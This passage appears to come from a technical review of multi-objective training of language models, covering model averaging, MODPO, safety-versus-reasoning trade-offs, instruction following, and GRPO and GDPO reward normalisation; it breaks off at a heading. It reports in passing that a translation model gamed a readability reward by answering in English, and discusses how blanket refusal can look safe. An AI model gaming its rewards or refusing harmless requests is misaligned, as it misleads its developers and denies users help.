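Averaging models worked about as well as a series of weighted-sum runs, with a fraction of the compute, when Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarise text with two reward models per task. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news articles the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for weighted sums, and on Reddit posts it was 1.176 and 1.186. The condition that averaging relies on fails for models trained from scratch, and the available proof covers only simple quadratic rewards. The LLaMA runs were also a fairly easy test because they trained only small matrices added to the frozen model.

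Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids reinforcement learning. It rearranges the formula for the KL-regularised optimum from the previous section. If $\pi$ is optimal for $w_1r_1+w_2r_2$, then for two answers to the same prompt the constant $Z$ cancels, which leaves

$$r_1(y_w)-r_1(y_l)=\frac{1}{w_1}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)}-w_2\big(r_2(y_w)-r_2(y_l)\big)\right]$$

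Passing this difference through $\sigma$ gives the probability that raters prefer $y_w$ on the first quality. A developer can therefore train a reward model for the second quality and then fit the policy directly to human comparisons on the first, much as in supervised learning. Each weight vector still needs its own training run, but the run takes less compute. Dividing by $w_1$ magnifies errors when $w_1$ is small, and the fixed comparisons include no feedback on the new policy's own answers.

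Models that take the weights as input need only one main training run for the whole front. *Rewards-in-Context* (2024) puts the reward scores of each training answer into its prompt, so that a user can later ask for a particular combination of scores. *Panacea* (2024) and *Conditional Language Policy* (2024) sample different weight vectors during training and let them alter some of the model's parameters. A single model may perform badly at some weightings because it has too little capacity or too little training on them. A user of *Rewards-in-Context* can also request scores that no answer can achieve, such as top scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness on a dangerous question.

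More recent work tries to choose preferences and models more efficiently. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) looks for a small set of models that covers many preferences, and *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses an adversarial distribution of preferences in training. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) is part of a line of research that balances objectives while the model writes its answer rather than during training.

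### Telling a real trade-off from poor training

All these methods find the best models among those already trained. Rame and colleagues note that the true front is unknown in real applications, so one has to define it relative to a training procedure. Better data, algorithms or settings make more models attainable, which can move the front outwards but never inwards. If a better method improves both objectives, the earlier model is not on the new front, and its apparent trade-off came at least partly from poor training.

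One experiment trained two copies of an image generator, one on a reward model called *ava* and the other on a reward model called *cafe*. An average of the two copies with 10% or 20% of the *cafe* copy mixed in scored higher than the pure *ava* copy on both rewards, including *ava* itself.

To test a suspected trade-off, researchers change the training method while keeping the starting model, training data and evaluation fixed. They need to test each method at several settings and checkpoints, because a single bad result may only mean that training went on too long. Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much of a difference is noise. Researchers also need to select checkpoints on one set of questions and score them on another. Otherwise the Pareto front will include checkpoints that scored well by chance, which favors the method with more checkpoints.

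This test can show that an apparent trade-off is false, but it can't prove that one is real, because an untried method might avoid it. Some trade-offs do follow from the task itself. For example, no answer can both give dangerous information in full and withhold it. The test can also mislead if it omits an objective. A model that refuses every request looks perfectly safe, and a developer who measures only safety and mathematics may not notice how many harmless requests a model refuses.

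### Safety training and reasoning

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described an early trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness in Anthropic's work on assistants. For reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, the best-known measurements come from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They used supervised fine-tuning to train s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, to imitate safe responses to 1,000 harmful questions. The training ran for five epochs and updated all the model's parameters. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, which has a short, fixed chain of thought followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, which has long chains of thought.

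| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

AIME and MATH-500 are mathematics benchmarks, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful prompts to which the model gave an answer that an automatic moderator judged harmful. No row dominates another, so the four models look just like a Pareto front. The damage from DirectRefusal is far too large to be noise. It left the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary instruction-tuned model from which s1.1-32B came. (SafeChain's ten-point drop on AIME is only three problems out of 30.)

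In the same study, however, training a second model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model lost reasoning ability without becoming safer, so this was bad training rather than a trade-off.

The term "safety tax" doesn't distinguish these cases. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as any drop in reasoning performance after safety training, while *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as an inevitable loss. Huang and colleagues call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable in their pipeline, but they tried only one training method.

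Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, changed the method and kept the DirectRefusal data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small correction:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the scale of the correction. The matrices $B$ and $A$ share an inner dimension $r$, which limits how many independent directions the layer can change in. Most of the experiments used $r=1$. On reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, full fine-tuning reproduced the tax. LoRA made the models about as safe while keeping reasoning close to its original level, with slight losses in a few cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model on coding. The researchers saved a checkpoint after each of ten epochs for LoRA but only five for full fine-tuning, which gave LoRA more chances to produce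 a good result. Still, the pattern held across two safety and four reasoning benchmarks.

They argue this happens because refusing harmful requests needs only a small change to the model, whereas full fine-tuning makes many unnecessary changes. They prove a version of this for linear regression, in which full fine-tuning erases the old skill but LoRA can retain it. The proof assumes that the old and new tasks depend on perpendicular sets of input directions, so one model can do both almost perfectly. It therefore shows that training can create a trade-off between compatible skills, but not that safety and reasoning are compatible in this way.

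LoRA also gave a poor trade-off when researchers used it to make a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, safer. They suggest that instruction following is a simpler skill and so easier to disturb. But *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) recommends LoRA for instruction-tuned models because it preserves their performance, so the reason for the failure remains uncertain.

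Reinforcement learning supplied a second reversal. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, trained two reasoning models on the prompts of a safety dataset called STAR-1. One version of each imitated the dataset's answers, and another learned from a reward model's scores of its own answers. For the two safety benchmarks, AttaQ and AIR-Bench, higher scores are safer:

| Model | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
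|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 92.0% | 46.3% | 30.5% |
| Supervised | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 91.8% | 46.9% | 31.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 92.3% | 49.5% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 96.4% | 74.2% | 40.6% |
| Supervised | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 95.5% | 74.7% | 42.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 96.4% | 75.2% | 44.1% |

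On the 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning beat both the starting model and supervised training on all six measures. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the GPQA score by 1.2 points, but a difference that small is hard to tell from noise. Most of the reasoning gains are also small, so the more cautious conclusion is that safety improved a great deal and reasoning stayed about the same.

The choice of data also mattered. Jia and colleagues found that supervised training on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B worse on all six measures, whereas training on STAR-1 did little harm. Their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training method, since reinforcement learning also used a reward model that the supervised run lacked. More importantly, AIR-Bench counts refusals as safe, and none of the six scores measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. Some of the harm may therefore have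 shifted to ordinary helpfulness.

Comparisons between finished models give weaker evidence because their training differs in many ways. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models and found that the three safest were reasoning models. So a model can reason well and be relatively safe, but this doesn't show whether those models would have reasoned better without safety training. The large losses in *Safety Tax* look mostly avoidable, though a small loss may remain, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports for earlier attempts to reduce the tax.

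### Reasoning training and instruction following

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied whether models become worse at following instructions as they learn to reason. They built MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with extra instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Of the 23 reasoning models they tested, the best followed every instruction on only 50.7% of the problems.

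They also trained several base models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, or on 18,000 worked solutions from a stronger model. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Training | All instructions followed | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Supervised | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a format reward | 14.5% | 24.8% |

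The format reward was a bonus of 0.1 for marking the reasoning with special tokens. Supervised training alone did worse on both mathematics and instruction following than either run with only reinforcement learning, so it is not on the Pareto front. The other four models are on the front, where better mathematics comes with worse instruction following. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, reinforcement learning with the format reward improved both, although the gain in instruction following was only four problems out of 420.

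In another experiment, Fu and colleagues varied the maximum answer length during reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They conclude that longer reasoning improves mathematics and harms instruction following. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, mathematics accuracy rose from 36.1% to 40.0%, while the number of problems on which the model followed every instruction fell from 72 to 71. Doubling the limit to 8,000 lowered that number to 60 but also slightly reduced mathematics accuracy, so this step doesn't show the trade-off they claim.

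They also observe that models rarely solve a problem and follow the instructions in the same answer, and infer that models often sacrifice one for the other. This doesn't follow, because even when the two are independent, a model that succeeds at each less than half the time will succeed at both less often than at only one. Three of the four models in their analysis had success rates below one half on both.

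Better training removes much of the conflict between objectives. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on instructions with several constraints, together with mathematics and science questions. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, rose from 61.7% to 71.7%, while its average over six general benchmarks stayed at 52.0%. Within that average, competition mathematics scores fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.9% on AIME 2024 and from 38.7% to 36.0% on AIME 2025, which could be noise or a small remaining trade-off.

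A partial reversal came from Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning either on mathematics or on instructions, and measured both skills on 290 MathIF prompts with 16 answers each:

| Training | Correct | Instructions followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| Mathematics | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% |
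| Instructions | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% |

In this experiment, mathematics training did not reduce instruction following, and instruction training did not reduce correctness. The joint rates are also close to those expected if correctness and instruction following were independent. After mathematics training, for example, the expected joint rate is 47.2% of 25.3%, or 11.9%. This check is rough because prompts differ in difficulty. The experiment had only one run per setting and used a different base model and training data from Fu and colleagues, so it limits the earlier finding but does not refute it.

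Wei and colleagues also show that whether a trade-off appears can depend on the measure. Mathematics training raised the average success rate on IFEval by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 answers fell by 9.8 points. The model had become more reliable on some prompts but no longer succeeded in any of the 32 answers on others. This is an improvement for someone who uses one answer per prompt, but it leaves fewer prompts with any successful answer for further reinforcement learning.

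Training on instructions made the model less likely to solve AIME problems in repeated attempts. The trained model increasingly opened with an answer instead of a derivation. When forced to begin with step-by-step reasoning, it solved more of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. At least part of the loss therefore came from how the model started its answers, which is easier to fix than a loss of mathematical ability.

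### Model size

Larger models seem to lose less accuracy when a prompt adds instructions to a mathematics problem. Fu and colleagues measured a relative loss of 40% for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 26% at 7 billion, 24% at 14 billion and 19% at 32 billion. In the Qwen3 series, the loss fell from 22% at 0.6 billion to 4% at 32 billion, although the 14-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion one.

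These figures measure how much following instructions worsens a single answer, and trade-offs caused by training show no such trend. After plain reinforcement learning on mathematics, the number of MathIF problems on which the model followed every instruction fell from 42 to 40 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 67 to 44 for Qwen2.5-7B. The larger model lost more, perhaps because the smaller one had little to lose. The largest safety losses occurred in models with 32 billion parameters and the successful reversals in models with 14 billion or fewer, but the training methods also differed. Isolating the effect of size would require training several sizes of the same model with the same methods and comparing their whole trade-off fronts.

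## How normalisation changes the weights that developers set

With GRPO, reward weights only partly control the update, although developers who vary them to trace a front assume that they control it fully. A reward's influence also depends on how much its scores vary among the answers to a prompt, and in some cases its weight has no effect.

### Weight times standard deviation

Write $z_k$ for reward $k$ after subtracting its group mean and dividing by its own standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The advantage that GRPO computes from a weighted sum is then

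$$A^{(j)}=\sum_k\frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sigma}\,z_k^{(j)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's totals. All the $z_k$ have the same spread, so the effective weight of reward $k$ is $w_k\sigma_k$, apart from the factor $1/\sigma$ that all the rewards share.

For a pass/fail reward with pass rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Suppose a model passes one check 50% of the time and another 95% of the time. The standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.22, so at equal weights the first check has about 2.3 times the influence of the second. If the second pass rate rises to 99%, the first check has about 5 times the influence.

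This is not necessarily a fault. GRPO divides all the rewards on a prompt by the same $\sigma$, so their ratio is the same as in an unnormalised sum. A check that nearly all answers pass helps little in telling better answers from worse ones, and its influence fades as the model learns to pass it.

The trouble starts when a reward varies a lot for reasons that have nothing to do with its importance, such as its scale or random noise. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that with equal weights and very large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is

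$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\operatorname{Cov}(r_i,r_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

If the rewards are uncorrelated, reward $i$'s correlation with the advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma$. If they are negatively correlated, it can be negative. For example, if two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5 and a correlation of −0.3, the first reward's correlation with the advantage is about −0.10. Training then tends to make answers that score well on the first reward less likely, even though its weight is positive.

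Something like this happened when Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for translation quality and another for readability. With GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its quality score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. A separate language model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time. When the researchers normalised each reward separately, that figure was 68.8%, and neither score fell.

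A weight can also cancel completely. If the answers to a prompt differ on only one reward, then $\sigma=w_k\sigma_k$ and the advantage is $z_k$ regardless of the weight. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports such a case, in which agents earned an extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Varying that reward's coefficient over a tenfold range made no systematic difference, and training collapsed at every setting.

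### Different totals with the same advantage

Liu and colleagues point out that normalisation can also discard information about how far apart the total rewards are. Suppose a model writes two answers to each prompt, and two pass/fail rewards score them. The pair of totals might be (0, 1), (0, 2) or (1, 2). For two numbers, the sample standard deviation is their difference divided by $\sqrt2$, so the size of the difference cancels and all three pairs get advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071. (The population standard deviation gives −1 and +1.) An answer that beats the other on both rewards therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that beats it on a single reward.

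Their remedy is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). It normalises each reward within the group, adds the results with the developer's weights, and normalises the total again over all answers in the batch:

$$z_k^{(j)}=\frac{r_k^{(j)}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},\qquad S^{(j)}=\sum_k w_k z_k^{(j)},\qquad \hat A^{(j)}=\frac{S^{(j)}-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(S)}$$

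The totals (0, 1) now give ±0.7071 after the second step, while (0, 2) gives ±1.4142. The third step preserves that ratio because it divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. It is meant to stop advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and some runs failed to converge without it. MO-GRPO, which came out a few months earlier, has the first two steps but not the third.

The two-answer example shows only a limited flaw in GRPO. GRPO still gives the right answer in each pair the higher advantage, but it loses information about how strongly one prompt should count compared with another. GDPO also fails in some of the cases it is meant to handle. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers whose scores are (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three answers zero advantage, and they write that GDPO would produce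 non-zero advantages. But the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and the combined advantage is still zero.

GDPO can also produce many more distinct advantage values than the methods it is compared with. *LightningRL* (2026) similarly reports fewer near-ties between answers after separate normalisation. The extra distinctions are useful only if they match what the developer wants, which has to be tested with training runs.

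### Tool calling and short mathematics

The best-replicated test in Liu and colleagues' paper concerns tool calling, in which the model has to choose the right tool and fill in its parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four answers per question. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. These are averages over five runs:

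| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO on the sum | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

On the 3-billion-parameter version, GDPO's lead shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

The 0% is odd at first sight, since dividing by $\sigma$ doesn't change the ratio between rewards on a prompt. It does change how much each prompt counts. When answers differ only in format, their totals differ by at most one point, whereas differences in correctness can reach six. With the division, both kinds of prompt produce updates of similar size. Without it, the format-only prompts count for little, which may be why the model never learned the format. (Leaving out the division is not always fatal, since DeepSeek did so for DeepSeek-V3.2.)

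For mathematics, Liu and colleagues combined a correctness reward with a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. Their models already reasoned well and wrote at length, so learning to be brief was much easier than learning to be right more often. With both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered better with GDPO, whereas with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

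On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model started at 55.4% accuracy, with 85.6% of answers over the limit. GRPO lowered accuracy to 50.2% and the share of answers over the limit to 2.1%. GDPO did better on both measures, lowering them to 53.1% and 0.2%.

Lowering the weight on length, the obvious response, had no clear effect until the weight reached 0.25. Halving it changed the share of over-length AIME answers from 2.1% to 2.3% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 0.8% with GDPO, while a weight of 0.25 raised the share to 4.9% and 3.9%. The cancellation described above probably explains part of this for GRPO. If all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, they differ only in length, so the model gets the full push towards brevity at any positive weight, often on the problems where it most needs to think for longer.

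Liu and colleagues removed this push with a gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers, so if no answer was correct, none was rewarded for being short. With GDPO and equal weights, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of over-length answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The accuracy gain amounts to between one and two of AIME's 30 problems.

They tried four length weights with both GRPO and GDPO, with and without the gate, and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. Adding the gate raised the average by 1.6 to 2.2 points in seven of the eight comparisons. Replacing GRPO with GDPO raised it by less than one point in six of eight comparisons and lowered it slightly in another. GDPO's more consistent benefit was fewer over-length answers at similar accuracy. Developers who mainly want correct answers should therefore probably try the gate first.

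The gate also made the weight more useful. With GRPO, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of over-length AIME answers from 29.2% to 51.2%, while with GDPO almost all of the increase came as the weight fell from 1 to 0.75.

For programming tasks, Liu and colleagues combined the gated length reward with a reward for passing tests. Test pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher with GDPO than with GRPO on the four benchmarks. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about equal, but programs from models trained with GDPO crashed less often and fewer answers exceeded the length limit.

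### The cost of equal influence

Separate normalisation keeps a reward influential after the model has almost mastered it. If one answer out of 16 fails a check, the mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation 0.24, so the failure gets an advantage of −3.87 on that reward. Suppose that half of the 16 answers are correct and that one of the correct ones is badly formatted:

| Answers | Number | GRPO on the sum | GDPO before the batch step |
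|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, good format | 7 | +1.13 | +1.26 |
| Correct, bad format | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 |
| Wrong, good format | 8 | −0.88 | −0.74 |

With equal weights, summing the rewards scores a correct answer in a bad format no higher than a wrong answer in a good one. GDPO scores the correct answer far lower than the wrong one, because hardly any other answers have a bad format.

The effect on the training objective is easiest to see for a single prompt and a very large group. Dividing a pass/fail reward by its standard deviation turns the gradient of $p$ into

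$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big)$$

On this new scale, going from 95% to 100% counts 4.5 times as much as going from 50% to 55%, whereas the two gains count equally in the weighted sum. GDPO therefore optimises a different objective, which strongly rewards eliminating rare failures, rather than just applying the developer's weights more faithfully. That may be right for a safety check, where the last few failures matter most, but it is harder to justify for formatting.

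Continuous rewards have a similar problem. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, updates are noisier on prompts whose rewards barely vary. GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, so it can magnify trivial differences in one reward even when the total varies widely. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that skewed or tied scores can concentrate most of the advantage on a single answer, and proposes a quantile-based normalisation that compresses extreme gaps.

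### Independent tests and rival methods

Other groups have since compared GDPO with the plain sum, with inconsistent results. In *Two is better than one* (2026), which also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two rewards, accuracy held its peak with separate normalisation and drifted down without it. Three papers that propose methods of their own report the following scores:

| Test | Before training | Sum | GDPO | Paper's own method |
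|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B (Jiang and colleagues) | 25.8% | 39.0% | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| Mathematics, 8B (Jiang and colleagues) | 33.3% | 46.3% | 14.7% | 47.5% |
| Tool use, 3B (Jiang and colleagues) | 36.1% | 51.0% | 52.7% | 56.7% |
| Tool use, 7B (Jiang and colleagues) | 47.8% | 58.4% | 60.1% | 63.0% |
| Mathematics, 7B (Wang, Chen and colleagues) | 47.8% | 33.2% | 42.6% | 49.9% |
| Molecule design, 7B (Gao and colleagues) | 33.7% | 24.2% | 9.5% | 48.9% |

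The mathematics tests also rewarded short answers, and the tool-use tests rewarded correct format. Each paper's method came first in that paper's test, as expected, so the comparison between the sum and GDPO is probably more trustworthy than the last column.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, report the most severe failure, in which GDPO left both of their mathematics models well below their starting accuracy, with nearly all answers within the length limit. Separate normalisation without the batch step scored 38.8% and 45.4%, almost the same as the sum, so separate normalisation alone can't explain the collapse. The batch step may be responsible, since it enlarges the remaining advantages when many prompts contribute nothing, but that is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that the same step makes training more stable. Alternatively, there may have been a problem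 with those particular runs.

Their own method, DVAO, normalises each reward separately and then weights it by its standard deviation:

$$A_{\text{DVAO}}^{(j)}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k z_k^{(j)}}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\big(r_k^{(j)}-\mu_k\big)}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}$$

The standard deviations in the numerator cancel, leaving the original weighted sum with a different denominator. Within any prompt, DVAO therefore has the same effective weights as plain GRPO. It differs in the size of the update, which shrinks on prompts where the rewards conflict. If DVAO is better than GDPO, the dominance of high-variance rewards was not the main problem in those experiments. *CorrGRPO* (2026) also rescales the advantages, and when combined with GDPO it multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same constant.

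Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, tackle the influence of nearly mastered rewards directly. They keep GDPO's separate normalisation but multiply each weight by a discount:

$$\tilde w_k=w_k\,(1-s_k)^{\gamma}$$

Here $s_k$ is the batch's average reward as a fraction of the possible range. If the whole batch resembles the 16 answers above, $1-s_k$ is 0.5 for correctness and 0.0625 for format. At $\gamma=1$, the advantage of the correct but badly formatted answer rises from −2.87 to +0.26 before the batch step, and it is positive for any $\gamma$ above about 0.65.

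If a pass/fail reward has the same pass rate $p$ on every prompt, setting $\gamma=0.5$ makes one point worth $1/\sqrt p$. When $p$ is near 1, this is almost the same as the point's value in the plain sum, so the discount undoes much of GDPO's change. Wang, Chen and colleagues got their best average accuracy at $\gamma=0.5$ in one study and preferred 0.75 in another.

In the second study, which used two or three runs per method, only their method ended above the starting accuracy, by about two points. GDPO beat the plain sum. DVAO scored below GDPO, the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues found. The discount can also leave too much weight on a reward that has a practical ceiling. If no model can score above 60% on it, $1-s_k$ never falls below 0.4, so the objective keeps that weight even when it can't improve further.

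*SAW* (2026) adjusts weights based on how much each reward varies during training, and came second in that study. *GD$^2$PO* (2026) addresses cases where normalised rewards pull in opposite directions on the same answer. It keeps only a fraction of the answers to each prompt and uses that fraction to scale the prompt's update.

In molecule design, the combining rule mattered far more than the normalisation. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to improve some properties of a molecule while preserving others. With plain averaging, both GRPO and GDPO made the model worse. Replacing the average with rules that emphasise the weakest property raised success to 39.7% for GRPO and 37.3% for GDPO, and putting the properties on a common scale raised it further, to 48.9% and 47.0%. Success requires several properties to be acceptable at once, which an average doesn't reward, however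 carefully its parts are normalised.

Some practitioners have gone back to gates. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes four GDPO variants that all failed to beat a baseline with a gate, and recommends making secondary rewards depend on correctness. The logs are weak evidence against GDPO itself, because one variant was unstable and another ran out of memory. *PAPO* (2026) combines a gate with separate normalisation by comparing the quality of reasoning only among correct answers. A wrong answer can't gain from good style, but a correct answer can still be penalised heavily if few others fail the quality check. If eight of 16 answers are correct and only one of these fails a pass/fail check, that answer gets $+1-2.65=-1.65$, while each wrong answer gets −1.

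### The same division across domains

When each prompt has only one reward, such as a verifier for mathematics or a reward model for chat, GRPO already equalises the scales by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In any group of $G$ answers whose scores are not all the same, the squared advantages add up to $G$, whether the scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Rescaling a whole domain's rewards therefore has no effect in this setup, whether a developer divides reward-model scores by 20, as Yin and colleagues did, or puts a larger weight on the mathematics reward. A developer who wants more emphasis on mathematics has to apply the weight after normalisation or include more mathematics prompts.

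Normalising by task predates language-model training. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained one agent on many Atari games, whose scores differ by orders of magnitude. PopArt normalises each game's returns with a running mean and standard deviation, so that games with large scores don't dominate learning. When these statistics change, it also adjusts the network's output layer to keep the unnormalised predictions the same. GRPO computes new statistics for every prompt, which equalises easy and hard prompts within a domain as well as the domains themselves.

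The exception is a prompt on which every answer gets the same score, since it contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. With a pass/fail reward and independent answers, the probability of such a tie is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

When all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, normalisation leaves nothing to learn from, and the prompt drops out of training. With 16 answers, the chance that all are correct is almost zero at a pass rate of 50%, but 44% at 95% and 85% at 99%. Very hard problems drop out in the same way when all the answers are wrong. In their mathematics runs, Liu and colleagues used dynamic sampling to keep such prompts from taking up space in the batch.

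Reward models almost never give two answers exactly the same score, so the prompts they score rarely drop out of training. After normalisation, scores of 7.01, 7.00, 7.00 and 6.99 produce advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as scores of 10, 5, 5 and 0. As a model learns to solve its mathematics problems, more of them stop contributing because all its answers get the same score, while chat prompts continue to produce full-sized advantages even when the differences between answers are mostly noise.

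## How a mixed batch divides each update among domains

A domain loses part of its update share when all the answers to a prompt get the same score. Its share also depends on how many prompts it supplies, how long its answers are and how strongly each token pulls on the parameters. The size of domain $d$'s contribution to the update is a product of four factors:

$$\lVert p_d\,g_d\rVert=p_d\;\ell_d\;a_d\;h_d$$

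As before, $p_d$ is the fraction of prompts from the domain. The length factor $\ell_d$ depends on how the loss averages over tokens, and $a_d$ is the average absolute advantage. The remaining factor, $h_d$, is the size of the gradient per token at an advantage of one, after gradients from opposing tokens cancel. A developer can read the first three from training logs, but must measure each domain's gradient separately to get $h_d$.

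### Long answers and short ones

The original version of GRPO averages the loss within each answer and then across answers, so every answer has the same weight and $\ell_d=1$. *DAPO* (2025) describes a widely used variant of GRPO that gives every token the same weight instead. If the average covers the whole batch, $\ell_d$ is the domain's mean answer length divided by the batch's mean answer length.

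Suppose half of the prompts are mathematics problems with 8,000-token answers and half are instructions with 400-token answers. Averaging over all tokens gives mathematics 95% of the weight, while averaging within each answer first gives each domain half. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes a rule that divides every answer's total by the same maximum length. Mathematics keeps its 95% under that rule, because tokens still count equally. The imbalance was even greater in one real mixed run, where instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the gradient tokens.

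Two runs with a "token-level" loss can also divide the same batch very differently, depending on which tokens the average covers. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, write the token-level formula with a divisor that counts only the tokens in the answers to one prompt. Long answers then outweigh short ones within a prompt, but every prompt has the same total weight. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, divide by the number of tokens in the whole mixed batch, which produces the 95%.

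Counting tokens still gives only a rough idea of update share, because token gradients partly cancel. If they all had the same size but pointed in unrelated directions, the length of their sum would grow with the square root of their number. The share of mathematics in the example would then be:

| Averaging | Token gradients aligned | Token gradients unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Over all tokens in the batch | 95% | 82% |
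| Within each answer, then across answers | 50% | 18% |

Real gradients probably lie between these extremes, so neither rule guarantees equal shares.

Developers usually choose the averaging rule for reasons unrelated to domains. According to *DAPO*, per-answer averaging taught the model too little from good long answers and failed to penalise long stretches of gibberish. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that the alternative, averaging over tokens, is biased because it gives wrong answers more weight if they are longer than correct ones. A developer who changes the rule to improve mathematics may unknowingly shrink instruction following's share of the update.

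Ties also change the shares. At a 95% pass rate in mathematics, 44% of groups of 16 answers tie. If no groups from instruction prompts tie, all remaining groups count equally, and token gradients are aligned, the mathematics share falls from 95% to 92% under batch-wide token averaging and from 50% to 36% under per-answer averaging.

### Large gradients without large gains

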